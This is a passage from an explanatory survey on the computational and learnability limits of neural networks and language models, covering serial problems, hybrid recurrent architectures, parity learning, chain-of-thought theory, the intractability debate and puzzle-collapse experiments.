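Liu and colleagues hypothesize that progress on many important problems in machine learning requires more serial steps, not just more parallel computation. They call this the Serial Scaling Hypothesis, and they call a problem **inherently serial** if it lies outside NC.

One example is Rule 110, a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1. Eight rules set each cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. Predicting a cell's value many steps later is P-complete, so there is no general shortcut unless P equals NC.

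They make a similar argument about physics. Billiard balls bouncing off walls and each other can imitate any computer, so predicting their exact positions can require following every collision. In video, the difficulty arises when an object moves out of view. A model that keeps track of the object's position and speed can update them each frame, but a model that has lost track must replay everything since the object was last visible.

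Liu and colleagues also cite experiments in which serial steps helped. In a simulated humanoid control task, networks with eight layers of width 256 did better than networks with four layers of width 4,096, which have roughly a hundred times as many weights. In mathematics, longer chains of thought beat majority votes among shorter ones at the same token budget. These results don't show that every parallel method would fail.

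These are worst-case results, so a parallel method may still solve most instances or give a good enough approximation. For problems outside P, the main obstacle is the total amount of computation.

Their definition also fits poorly with the known limits of transformers. The five-cup problem is in NC, so it doesn't count as inherently serial, yet no fixed number of layers is enough to solve it if TC0 differs from NC1. Liu and colleagues also list RNNs among the methods that can solve serial problems, but a log-precision RNN can't do so in one pass over the input, because everything it can decide that way is in L, which is inside NC. Storing a row of 1,000 cells under Rule 110 takes 1,000 bits, while the state of such an RNN grows only with log n. The RNN would need a much larger memory or a chain of thought.

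The argument about mathematics is weaker still. Liu and colleagues compare school word problems to evaluating an arithmetic circuit, which is P-complete. But P-completeness is defined for arbitrarily long problems, and a typical word problem takes only a few steps, so the comparison provides little evidence about how hard word problems are.

### Does more expressive power make training more efficient?

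An architecture that can solve more formal problems might still be no better at ordinary language tasks. The most direct test is Olmo Hybrid, which the Allen Institute for AI built to match its transformer Olmo 3. Merrill, Li and colleagues replaced three-quarters of the attention layers with Gated DeltaNet, a version of DeltaNet whose state can fade over time. They also included the negative-eigenvalue extension. The two models have 7.0 and 6.8 billion weights, and both trained on about 6 trillion tokens.

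The hybrid reached the same accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, with 49% fewer tokens, and the same loss (prediction error) on web text with 35% fewer. On a test of long texts with 64,000 tokens, it scored 76.9 against 70.9 when both models used the same method of extension to long inputs. With a different method, the hybrid scored 85.0.

They also trained smaller models under closer controls, at seven sizes from 60 million to 1 billion weights and with five amounts of data for each. For each architecture, they fitted the formula

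loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. With both exponents fixed at 0.22, B was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer, and the 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. Because the exponent is small, this 12% difference in B is worth a lot of data. The transformer would need about 1.8 times as many tokens to make the last term equally small.

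The result is less certain when all the coefficients can vary. The hybrid's projected loss at 10²² operations is then 0.042 lower, with an interval from 0.14 lower to 0.06 higher.

Merrill, Li and colleagues use a simple model of learning to explain why expressive power might help. In the model, language consists of many separate tasks, some much more common than others, and a network learns each one after seeing enough examples. If the architecture can't express a task exactly, the network can still memorise answers for common inputs, but this takes more data. Greater expressive power therefore lowers B and leaves the exponents unchanged, as in the experiments.

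For example, suppose the hybrid can express every task but the transformer can't express a fifth of them, and each of those takes ten times as many examples to learn. The formula in their theorem then gives roughly the measured gap in B. They caution against relying on such numbers, and they assume from the start that a network needs more examples to learn tasks it can't express. If the model is right, though, a limit on expressive power increases the number of examples needed for further progress but doesn't stop it.

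Their own comparisons cast doubt on expressive power as the explanation. At the 1-billion-weight scale, the transformer scored 0.682 bits per byte on a set of mathematics, code and question-answering tasks, where lower is better. The hybrid scored 0.669 with the negative-eigenvalue extension and 0.667 without it. The extension made almost no difference here, although it had made a large one to the small networks that tracked shuffles. Qwen 3.5 and Kimi Linear, two other large hybrids, don't use it.

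Hybrids that combine attention with Mamba2, a successor to Mamba, remain in TC0. They did worse than the transformer at 1 billion weights (0.698), which fits the theory, but better at all six smaller sizes. Recurrent layers therefore seem to have advantages unrelated to the complexity class. Merrill, Li and colleagues suggest that one may be more stable training. They leave open whether Gated DeltaNet has extra expressive power even without the extension.

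The advantage also did not extend to long reasoning. After both 7-billion-weight models trained on reasoning examples, the hybrid was 5.6 points ahead on MMLU but 2.4 points behind on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition. After further training to answer without long reasoning, the hybrid scored 10.2 on the AIME and the transformer scored 20.4. Merrill, Li and colleagues reused training data designed for Olmo 3, and they think better-suited data would help. They also found that rounding errors build up in the recurrent state. The setting that prevented this slowed the hybrid to 1,066 tokens per second on 32,000-token texts, compared with 1,247 for the transformer.

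## Can training find what a network is able to compute?

Even where suitable weights exist, training has to find them, starting from random weights and a set of examples. Most neural networks learn by **gradient descent**. For each weight, the software calculates the gradient, which is how fast the network's average error would change if that weight changed slightly. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats the process many thousands of times.

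This method can fail on a task that a very small network could perform. Suppose each example is a string of 100 random bits. Ten of these bits determine the label, which is 1 if an odd number of them are ones. The training data contain many labeled strings but don't identify the ten bits.

A network with a single hidden layer of ten nodes can compute this function. The first node switches on if at least one of the ten bits is a one, the second if at least two are, and so on. The output adds the odd-numbered nodes and subtracts the even-numbered ones. With three ones, the first three nodes are on, so the output is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. With four ones, the output is 0.

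### Why gradients reveal so little about parity

The usual explanation comes from the **statistical query** model, which Michael Kearns introduced in 1993. A learner in this model can only ask for the average of some quantity over the examples, and the answer may contain a small error. It never sees individual examples. Gradient descent comes close to this model because each gradient is an average over examples.

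With labels of +1 and −1, the correlation of two functions is the average of their product over all inputs. Any two different parities have a correlation of 0. For example, the parity of bits 1 and 2 agrees with the parity of bits 1 and 3 exactly when bits 2 and 3 are equal, which is true of half of all strings.

If the error is the squared difference between output and label, the gradient for a weight is twice the average of

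(output − label) × g

where g is the rate at which the output changes with that weight. The label appears in only one term, and that term is the correlation between the hidden parity and g. The function g depends on the network and not on the labels. So the gradient contains information about the ten hidden bits only if g happens to correlate with the right parity.

But g cannot correlate strongly with many parities at once. The parities are uncorrelated with each other, so they behave like perpendicular axes. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squares of g's correlations with them sum to at most the average of g², which we can take to be 1. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten bits from 100, so the average squared correlation is at most one in 17 trillion, and a typical correlation is at most 0.00000024.

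An average over m random examples has a random error of about 1/√m, so distinguishing a correlation this small from zero takes about 17 trillion examples. With far fewer, the gradients look much as they would if the labels were random.

| Relevant bits out of 100 | Possible sets of bits | Typical correlation, at most | Examples needed to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,950 | 0.014 | About 5,000 |
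| 3 | 161,700 | 0.0025 | About 160,000 |
| 5 | 75 million | 0.00012 | About 75 million |
| 10 | 17 trillion | 0.00000024 | About 17 trillion |
| 50 | 10²⁹ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ | About 10²⁹ |

The difficulty comes from the method, because another method learns the same function from very little data. Each example gives one equation about which bits matter, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. With 110 random examples, the equations have a unique solution more than 99.9% of the time, and a computer can find it in a fraction of a second. (This works only if all the labels are right. If a small fixed share of them are wrong, nobody knows a polynomial-time method, and some cryptography relies on there being none.)

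The argument also assumes that gradients contain some error. Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon proved in 2020 that gradient descent on one example at a time, with precise enough arithmetic and a specially designed starting network, can imitate any efficient learning method, including the one that solves equations. Nobody trains networks from such a starting point, so this exception has little practical value.

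### Functions that depend on every bit

The counting argument does not cover the parity of the whole string, because each length has only one such function and a designer could build it into the starting weights. Transformers still have trouble learning it, even though Chiang and Cholak found weights that compute it.

Michael Hahn and Mark Rofin explained this in 2024 in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* The **sensitivity** of a function at a given input is the number of bits that would each change the output if flipped alone. For the parity of 101 bits, it is always 101. For a majority vote among 101 bits, a single flip matters only when the vote is 51 to 50, and the average sensitivity is about 8.

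Hahn and Rofin proved that transformers with high sensitivity on long inputs occupy isolated points in the space of possible weights. A small change to the weights is enough to destroy this sensitivity, and the change needed shrinks as the input gets longer. Gradient descent is unlikely to reach such a point, because it moves in steps of limited size and tends to settle where small changes do little harm. Training therefore favours functions that depend on few input bits at a time.

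This fits the finding by Amiri and colleagues that networks could learn to write running parities only when the intervals between them were short. With short intervals, each result depends on only a few inputs, so the network never has to compute a highly sensitive function in one pass.

### What intermediate steps change

A chain of thought helps with the hidden ten bits for a similar reason. Suppose the training data include the parity of the first two relevant bits, then of the first three, and so on up to all ten. Each of the nine steps combines two earlier tokens. At each step there are between 4,950 and 5,778 possible pairs instead of 17 trillion sets, so the correlations are large enough to detect with a few thousand examples.

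Juno Kim and Taiji Suzuki turned this idea into a theorem about transformers in 2024. They proved that with only the final labels, any finite-precision gradient method needs a very large number of updates to learn the parity of a hidden set of bits. A one-layer transformer could learn the task in a single update when the training objective also included the intermediate parities and the model received the correct earlier steps as input. It could also learn efficiently while generating its own earlier steps if extra data allowed it to check them.

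Looking for a general rule, Abbe and four co-workers defined the globality degree of a task in 2024. It is roughly the smallest number of tokens one has to consider together to do noticeably better than guessing, if one already knows how often each token occurs. For the hidden parity it is ten. In another of their examples, roads form either one large ring or two rings of half the size, and the task is to tell whether two towns are connected. Looking at a few roads doesn't help, because short stretches look the same in both cases. They argued, with experiments and with proofs under extra assumptions, that ordinary transformers cannot efficiently learn tasks whose globality degree grows with the input.

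In the analysis, training on suitable intermediate steps removed this barrier, but giving networks blank space for intermediate work did not. Networks generalised to longer problems much better with some kinds of steps than with others. They did best when each new step depended only on the question and the previous step, so they could repeat the same operation however long the problem was.

Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) went beyond parity in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*. They proved that gradient descent can learn chains of thought for NC1-complete problems, which a single pass probably cannot solve at every length. They analysed a one-layer transformer without position encodings on puzzles made of clauses such as b = +a, c = −b and a = −1. The network has to write out the values one at a time, first a = −1, then b = −1, then c = +1.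 The puzzle becomes the cup game if the values are the five places in a row and each clause applies a shuffle.

They proved that the network learns to solve puzzles of a fixed length, and that its success on longer ones depends on the kind of action in the clauses. In the easier case, exactly one action leads from any value to any other, as with turning a six-position dial. The trained network then solves puzzles of length up to d^c, where d is the greatest length their setting allows and c is a constant between 0 and 1. In the ball-tracking version of the cup game, many actions have the same effect on the ball. For example, 24 of the 120 shuffles move it from place 1 to place 3. A network trained on this task solves puzzles only up to a constant multiple of its training length.

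Huang and colleagues trace the difference to attention. To write the next value, the network has to attend to its latest answer and to the clause that applies to that answer. Training concentrates attention sharply on these two places with the dial, but with the ball some attention still goes to other clauses. By this criterion, a chain that records the arrangement of all five cups should be easier to extend than one that records only the ball, because exactly one shuffle leads from any full arrangement to any other.

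Self-training can overcome the limit. The network solves puzzles up to twice as long as those it has trained on, writing out the steps, and trains on its own solutions. Each round doubles the length, so going from 2 to 1,024 takes nine rounds. Huang and colleagues proved that the number of rounds needed to reach the maximum length d is proportional to log d. Their experiments with the cup shuffles showed the same round-by-round improvement.

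These theorems concern small networks and artificial tasks, and the training data contain correct intermediate steps, at least at the start. Feedback on the final answer alone would be much less useful. Suppose a model has found nine of the ten relevant bits and writes a perfect chain for those nine. Its answers will be right half the time, the same as guessing, so the feedback gives no sign that it is close. Language models usually have a better start because their training text includes a lot of worked mathematics and explained reasoning.

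### Problems that are hard for every training method

A different training method could avoid the trouble with parity. But older results show that, if standard assumptions hold, no efficient method can solve certain learning problems.

In 1988, Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network with three nodes can fit a given set of examples exactly. Two of the nodes each switch on if a weighted sum of all the input bits passes a threshold, and the third combines their outputs. If P differs from NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find weights that fit the examples when such weights exist.

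Their proof uses a problem that was already known to be NP-complete. The task is to divide a group of people into two teams so that no committee ends up entirely on one team. Each input bit stands for one person, and there are three kinds of training example:

- The string of all zeros has the label 1.
- Each string that marks a single person has the label 0.
- Each string that marks all the members of a committee has the label 1.

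In the simplest version, the third node switches on only if both of the others are on. A string that marks one person has the label 0, so it must switch off at least one of the first two nodes, and we can put the person on the team that belongs to that node. A committee's string has the label 1, so it must leave both nodes on. If the committee's members were all on one team, their weights would add up and switch off that team's node, so no committee can be all on one team. Any weights that fit the examples therefore give a valid division into teams, and we can also construct weights that fit from any valid division.

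A small change to the network makes these examples easy. If the third node switches on when either of the others does, one node can detect strings with no ones, the other can detect strings with at least two, and together they fit all the examples. Blum and Rivest had to add further examples to rule out this solution. They also described a case in which a richer network makes a hard training problem easier, and concluded that choosing the right network for the data matters a great deal.

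In 1989, Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant proved a result about learning that still holds when the network is richer. Their proof uses public-key cryptography, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the owner of a secret key can decrypt it. Anyone can therefore produce training data by encrypting random bits and recording each bit next to its encrypted form. A learning method that could use these data to predict the bits behind new encrypted messages even slightly better than chance would break the code.

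For some cryptosystems, including RSA, a TC0 circuit can decrypt messages if the secret key is built into it and its input includes certain powers of the encrypted message. So if RSA is secure, TC0 contains functions that no efficient method can learn from examples, whatever form the learned program takes. A shallow network with the right weights could compute such a function, but finding those weights efficiently from examples would amount to breaking RSA.

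Neither result shows that learning from photographs or ordinary text is hard. Blum and Rivest's examples encode a puzzle, and the task is to fit all of them exactly with the smallest possible network. In practice, engineers use networks with billions of weights and accept some errors. Kearns and Valiant's labels come from a system that experts designed to hide every useful pattern, but natural data are full of patterns. For example, neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours, and people can usually understand a sentence without knowing how its author's brain works. Language models do not need to decode the encrypted text on the internet.

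Nobody has proved that learning from natural data is easy either, because such a proof would need a mathematical description of that data, and nobody has one.

### The Ingenia theorem

In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) sorts well-known sceptical arguments by whether they claim that human-level language is uncomputable, intractable, unlearnable, beyond what a network can represent, or not a computation at all. He finds that a surprising number belong under "unlearnable". For example, Yann LeCun argues that language models lack a model of the world. A large enough network could probably represent one, so Guerzhoy takes the question to be whether it could learn one from text.

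Most of these arguments are informal, but van Rooij, Guest and colleagues offer a proof in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They claim that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is computationally intractable, and that any AI system built in the next few decades will therefore be at best a "decoy".

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D, which pairs situations with the ways people behave in them. Her data contain no errors, and she may use any machine learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. The researchers also grant that human cognition is a form of computation, so a suitable program exists.

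A situation s is a string of n bits. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours that count as human-like in situation s. The problem, which they call **AI-by-Learning**, is to find a program A of at most K bits such that

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

The left side is the probability that the program behaves in a human-like way in a random situation. The fraction on the right is the probability that a random behaviour would be human-like, and ε(n) is the required improvement over chance. Ingenia only has to succeed with probability δ(n). Both ε(n) and δ(n) can be very small, as long as they shrink no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n.

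This requires the program to do only slightly better than chance. If each situation is 10,000 bits long, one of the two possible behaviours is human-like, and ε(n) = 1/n², the program would need to be right 50.000001% of the time.

The proof relies on a problem called **Perfect-vs-Chance**. The input is a way to sample strings with one-bit labels, along with a size limit k and a promise that one of two statements is true:

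1. Some efficient program of size at most k predicts the label perfectly.
2. No program of size at most k, however slow, does noticeably better than a coin toss.

In the second case, the advantage over a coin toss is at most 1/2^(n^(1−c)) for a constant c between 0 and 1. For n = 10,000 and c = ½, this bound is 2^(−100). Although the two cases are very different, Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that it is NP-hard to tell which one holds.

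Van Rooij and colleagues then show that a fast method for AI-by-Learning would solve this problem too. Call the method M.

1. Give M samples from the Perfect-vs-Chance distribution, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, with K = k.
2. Test the program that M produces on fresh samples, and count how often it is right.
3. Repeat both steps many times and keep the best program.
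4. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

If a perfect program exists, each run of M has a fair chance of finding a program that beats a coin toss. Even if only 1% of runs succeed, the chance that 500 runs all fail is below 1%. If no program of size k beats a coin toss, M can't produce one. The procedure therefore gives the right answer with high probability in polynomial time. Most theorists believe that no such procedure exists for an NP-hard problem, even with the help of randomness. If they are right, M can't exist either.

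Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that because engineers can only use methods that finish in a feasible time, whatever they build must fail even the low standard in the theorem and be wrong in exponentially many situations. They argue that present systems seem human-like because people test them too gently, and they cite studies in which seemingly human-like abilities disappeared under closer examination. They also argue that engineers can't build a mind piece by piece, because if they could feasibly build all the parts and put them together, they could feasibly build the whole, which the theorem rules out.

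### Does the theorem apply to human behaviour?

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, argues that the proof changes the meaning of D from the distribution of human behaviour, as in Ingenia's task, to any distribution that a polynomial-time program can sample from. A method could work well on human behaviour and still fail on Hirahara's distributions, so the first step of the procedure may fail even if Ingenia has succeeded at her actual task.

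The proof does hold if M has to learn from every such distribution. According to Guerzhoy, the appendix to the original article requires this. But then the theorem shows only that some functions are easy to compute and hard to learn, which theorists have known since the 1980s from results such as Kearns and Valiant's.

Guerzhoy notes that the proof uses no facts about people, so one could replace "human behaviour" with "the labels in ImageNet", a well-known collection of photographs, and prove in the same way that learning to recognise the objects in them is intractable. Neural networks have been able to recognise these objects since 2012. The proof would also apply to deciding whether an image's average brightness is above or below the midpoint, which is trivial to learn.

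He compares the mistake to calling a particular logic puzzle intractable because it belongs to an NP-complete class. Satisfiability is NP-complete in general, but it is easy when every condition involves at most two variables. Whether human behaviour resembles the easy cases or the hard ones depends on its structure, which the theorem does not describe.

The objection also undermines the claim that the theorem gives a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task. Van Rooij and colleagues reason that if learning is intractable with perfect data, it must be even harder with messy data. That would follow if their version of the task were easier than the real one in every respect, but it is harder in one important respect because it requires a method that can cope with any distribution.

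One defence of the theorem is that its proof uses only distributions that a polynomial-time program can sample from, and human behaviour may well be such a distribution. Van Rooij and colleagues consider this restriction significant, as Guerzhoy acknowledges. They also stress that human cognition is general, since people can produce an unlimited number of different thoughts and sentences, and with pen and paper can in principle carry out any computation. If so, human behaviour includes working out encryption functions by hand, and therefore includes some of the hard distributions.

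Guerzhoy considers this defence and finds it incomplete. The restriction to distributions that a fast program can sample still allows cryptographic ones, and nobody has shown that these make up an important part of what people do. People usually write down the steps of a long calculation, and data that include those steps may be much easier to learn from. The results on parity with a chain of thought support this point. If the data leave out the steps, or a secret key, learning may well be impossible, but a model can be human-like without predicting the output of someone's secret code. He adds that people may use only algorithms that already exist as computer code, and a model could learn those from the code.

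The theorem's low standard is also a problem for the defence. Even if a small part of human behaviour is impossible to predict, a program can match people on the rest and do far better than chance overall. Language models already predict the next word of human writing much better than random guesses from the vocabulary would. The studies that van Rooij and colleagues cite may show that AI systems differ from people in important ways, but they don't confirm that these systems fail the theorem's standard, because a system can differ from people in many ways and still beat chance by a wide margin.

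Van Rooij has continued to criticise the claims that psychologists hear about AI. Guerzhoy's rebuttal appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the original article.

Van Rooij and colleagues object to the claim that human-level AI is inevitable, because anyone who makes it would need to show that a feasible method exists and that they have it. Guerzhoy agrees that there is no such proof. He says he has shown only a gap in their argument, and that learning human behaviour could still turn out to be intractable.

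In his 2026 paper, Guerzhoy also argues from the origin of human beings. If producing creatures with human-level language is intractable for any physical process, then either P equals NP or an exponentially unlikely event took place on Earth. Guerzhoy finds the first option easier to believe. But a third possibility follows from his own criticism of the theorem. A problem that is hard in the worst case can have easy instances, and evolution had to solve only one. Evolution also didn't learn from examples of human behaviour, so its success is weak evidence about how much data a machine would need.

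To repair the theorem, someone would have to define human-like behaviour precisely and then prove that this particular distribution is hard to learn. The proof would also have to account for **inductive bias**, the tendency of a learning method to prefer some functions over others. Averaged over all possible functions, no method does better than any other, but on a given kind of data the right bias can help enormously. Convolutional networks, for example, apply the same small filters across a whole image, which suits photographs because an object looks much the same wherever it appears. Guerzhoy accepts that nobody may ever find an equally suitable bias for human behaviour as a whole, but he knows of no proof that none exists.

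## Do the predicted failures appear in real models?

The theorems about single passes predict that a network should solve tasks with many dependent steps when it writes the steps out, and fail on long inputs when it can't. The closest test so far is *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026), which removed models' chains of thought and compared the remaining accuracy with what the theory allows.

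### The ceiling of a task

He and colleagues define the **ceiling** of a task as the best accuracy that a constant-depth, polynomial-size circuit can reach on random inputs. The depth and the polynomial must stay fixed as the inputs grow, because a large enough circuit could store every answer for any single input length in a table.

Adding up a list of turns on a dial with 60 positions only requires counting, so the ceiling on accuracy is 100%. Suppose the turns are replaced with shuffles from A5, the 60 rearrangements of five cups that an even number of swaps can produce. If TC0 differs from NC1, the ceiling drops to 1 in 60, the same as guessing, plus an amount that shrinks as the list grows.

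This is stronger than what follows directly from Barrington's theorem, which implies only that a shallow circuit gets some lists wrong. He and colleagues build on a 2013 result by Eric Miles and Emanuele Viola to show that it does no better than guessing on typical lists. Suppose a circuit did slightly better. One could then disguise any particular list by inserting a random shuffle and its reverse between each pair of neighbours, adding random shuffles at both ends, and merging everything back into a list of the original length. The disguised list is completely random, and undoing the shuffles at the ends turns its answer into an answer for the original. One could run the circuit on thousands of separate disguises of the same list and identify the right answer from the pattern of results. The circuit would then work on every list, which is impossible if TC0 differs from NC1.

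The argument requires a group with no partial shortcut. With all 120 rearrangements of five cups, a circuit can count the odd shuffles and rule out half the possible answers, so the ceiling on its accuracy is 1 in 60 instead of 1 in 120.

The **necessity theorem** of He et al. applies the ceiling to chains of thought. If a model's chain is replaced with text that doesn't depend on it, such as dots, random tokens or the question repeated, then for long enough inputs the model's accuracy cannot exceed the ceiling, however it was trained. The proof is that the answer then depends only on one pass over the question and the replacement text, and a constant-depth circuit can simulate that pass.

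### Small networks with known ceilings

He et al. trained transformers with two, four or eight layers on lists of 8 to 128 elements. Some learned to write the combined result so far after each element, and the four-layer networks that did this solved the A5 task perfectly at every length. When the researchers replaced these intermediate results, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about what guessing gives (1.7%).

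That fall is weaker evidence than it seems, because it also happened with the 60-position dial, where the ceiling is 100%. A network that has only learned to read its answer from a chain has no other method to use. A better test is to train networks without a chain from the start. He and colleagues did this too, and gave the networks the correct running result at every position so that they did not lack feedback.

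| Task, with 128 elements | Ceiling | Four layers, trained without a chain | Trained with a chain, then chain replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dial with 60 positions | 100% | About 100% | About 1.7% |
| Even shuffles of four cups, plus a five-position dial | 100% | About 25% | About 1.7% |
| All shuffles of five cups | 1.7% | About 1.7% | About 0.8% |
| Even shuffles of five cups (A5) | 1.7% | About 1.7% | About 1.7% |

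The networks without a chain of thought never beat the ceiling, and they reached it on three of the four tasks. The exception was the second task, where they learned the part of the answer that counting can supply and guessed the rest. Weights that solve the whole task exist, but training did not find them, much as with parity.

More layers delayed the collapse. On A5, a network without a chain could follow a stretch of at most about 8 elements with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight. These lengths stayed about the same however long the whole list was. The networks did better than the trend that Merrill and Sabharwal measured on the same group, which would give only about 31 elements for eight layers. The figures are not strictly comparable, because Merrill and Sabharwal required 95% accuracy and He and colleagues required 90%. Neither set of measurements is an upper limit on what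 a network of a given depth can do.

He and colleagues also trained four-layer networks to write only every second running result, every fourth, and so on. All of these networks did no better than chance, even though a network that can follow 30 shuffles in one pass should easily be able to combine two per step. The theory allows such shortened chains, so the failure must come from training and does not confirm the theory's predictions.

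### Open models without their chains

He and colleagues then gave the A5 task to Qwen3 open models with 4 to 32 billion weights. The prompt described an object in one of 60 orientations, a list of rotations, and a table showing where each rotation leads. With a chain of at most 2,048 tokens, the largest model named the final orientation 62% of the time for four rotations, 29% for eight and 4% for sixteen. With the chain replaced, no model scored above 3% for any length of list.

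The theory explains little of this. Two rounds of merging are enough for four rotations, and a model of this size has dozens of layers, so the models probably didn't fail without a chain because they lacked depth. A chain of 2,048 tokens leaves 128 tokens for each of sixteen table lookups, so the theory doesn't explain why they failed with a chain either. Without a chain, the models also did about equally badly on the two tasks whose ceiling is 100%, where He and colleagues report that they had expected almost no drop.

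They also tested mathematics problems on three distilled versions of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 to 14 billion weights, and on the 32-billion-weight Qwen3. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, replacing the chain with filler lowered accuracy by 52 to 60 percentage points. On two years of the harder AIME competition, Qwen3's accuracy fell by 82 and 69 points.

Nobody knows the ceiling for these problems, so the necessity theorem gives no numerical prediction. A fixed set of 500 questions has no ceiling in the technical sense, because the definition concerns inputs that keep getting longer. A model may also lose accuracy because it learned in training to rely on a chain, even on a task that needs no serial steps. In an example from He and colleagues' own data, Qwen3 had to count the marked items in a list, which a shallow circuit can do. With sixteen items, the 32-billion-weight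 model scored 97% with its chain and 17% with filler.

The experiments do show that these models use what they write. He et al. cut off Qwen3's chains of thought on the 2024 AIME and forced an immediate answer. With the first 25%, 50% and 75% of the chain, the model was right 13%, 33% and 60% of the time. The correct answer already appeared in the part that was kept in 16%, 38% and 68% of cases. The model rarely gave a correct answer that it had not already written in the chain.

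### Puzzles and the collapse in accuracy

Public debate about the limits of language models has centred on puzzles. An early example, *Faith and Fate* (2023) by Nouha Dziri and co-workers, tested models on multiplication, logic puzzles and a dynamic programming problem. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time, but two four-digit numbers only 4% of the time. Dziri and co-workers argued that models match fragments of calculations seen in training, and that small errors at each step make long calculations almost certain to fail. Their main tests predate models trained to write long chains of thought.

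In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested such models on four puzzles whose size could be increased step by step, using a simulator to check every move. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, each made 25 attempts at every size, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens.

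Accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size in every puzzle. For the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks, which take 127 and 255 moves respectively. In River Crossing, where pairs of people cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left together, most models failed from three pairs onward, although the solution has only 11 moves. Near the point of collapse, the models began to write fewer reasoning tokens, even though they had most of their token allowance left. When the prompt contained a correct method for the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse came at about the same number of disks.

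Alex Lawsen objected within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a comment that he says Claude Opus mostly wrote. He made three main points.

Lawsen's first objection is that a full solution for 15 disks takes about 330,000 tokens, at about ten per move, so a model with a 64,000-token limit could not print it. He also cites a replication in which a model described the pattern and then wrote that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. His second objection is that River Crossing with six or more pairs and a boat for three has no solution, yet the simulator counted every attempt as a failure. Third, he asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and they nearly always succeeded in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran too few trials for a reliable percentage.

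Shojaee and colleagues responded by removing Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs from their paper. This did not change the main finding, because the collapses came at smaller sizes. Lawsen accepts that the models failed well before they reached the token limit, and suggests that they ended their answers early. That may explain some failures but not all, because the models also made mistakes in the moves they did write. With eight disks, the first illegal move typically came after about 40 of the 255 moves needed.

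Shojaee and colleagues reject the test with programs because they wanted to measure whether a model can carry out the steps itself. This is a reasonable aim for a study of reasoning, but it is less relevant to what an AI system can achieve, since most systems can run code.

These collapses are not the failures that the circuit theorems predict. The models wrote chains of thought, and a transformer with a long enough chain can carry out any polynomial-time procedure. The Tower of Hanoi also isn't a serial problem in the relevant sense. The number of the disk that moves at step k is one more than the number of zeros at the end of k in binary. Step 12 is 1100, which ends in two zeros, so disk 3 moves. The pegs follow a similar rule, so a constant-depth circuit could produce any single move in the solution without working out the earlier ones.

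The order in which the puzzles became hard also fits the theory poorly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on the 31-move Tower of Hanoi but failed the 11-move River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues think this is probably because larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, and they caution that a problem's computational complexity is a poor predictor of how hard it will be for a model.

### How small errors accumulate

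A model can fail at a long task even if every step is easy. If each step succeeds with probability p and errors are independent, the chance of completing s steps without an error is

p^s

A model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time completes a 1,000-step task 37% of the time and a 10,000-step task 0.005% of the time. The task length at which it succeeds half the time is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, or 693 steps at this accuracy. Reducing the error rate to one in 10,000 raises that length to about 6,900 steps. Accumulating errors therefore don't impose a fixed limit on task length, because halving the error rate doubles the length a model can reach.

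Independent errors cannot fully explain the Tower of Hanoi results. If a model solves the 31-move version 97% of the time and its error rate per move stays constant, it should solve the 255-move version about 78% of the time, but the models scored close to zero. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy also collapsed when it always chose its most likely token, which removes random errors from sampling. The models apparently made more errors per move as the puzzle and their own output grew longer.

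Software can keep each step short. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system called gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model without special training for long reasoning, separately for every move. Each call received the general strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and returned the next move and the new position. The error rate per move hardly changed as the number of disks grew, which fits the idea that long outputs caused much of the earlier trouble. (Shojaee and colleagues tested different models, so the comparison is only suggestive.)

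One call per move would still not have been enough, because even an error rate of one in 1,000 makes a million correct moves practically impossible. The system therefore repeated each call until one answer had three more votes than any other. If the correct answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong answer, it wins a vote with a required lead of k with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

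The chance of completing the whole task is the model's per-step accuracy raised to the power of the number of steps. The table shows this chance for a model that gets 99.9% of steps right.

| Required lead | Chance of completing 1,000 steps | Chance of completing 1,048,575 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 37% | Effectively zero |
| 2 | 99.9% | 35% |
| 3 | 99.9999% | 99.9% |

A lead of three takes slightly more than three calls per step on average. The necessary lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so even very long tasks can be done reliably with few calls per step.

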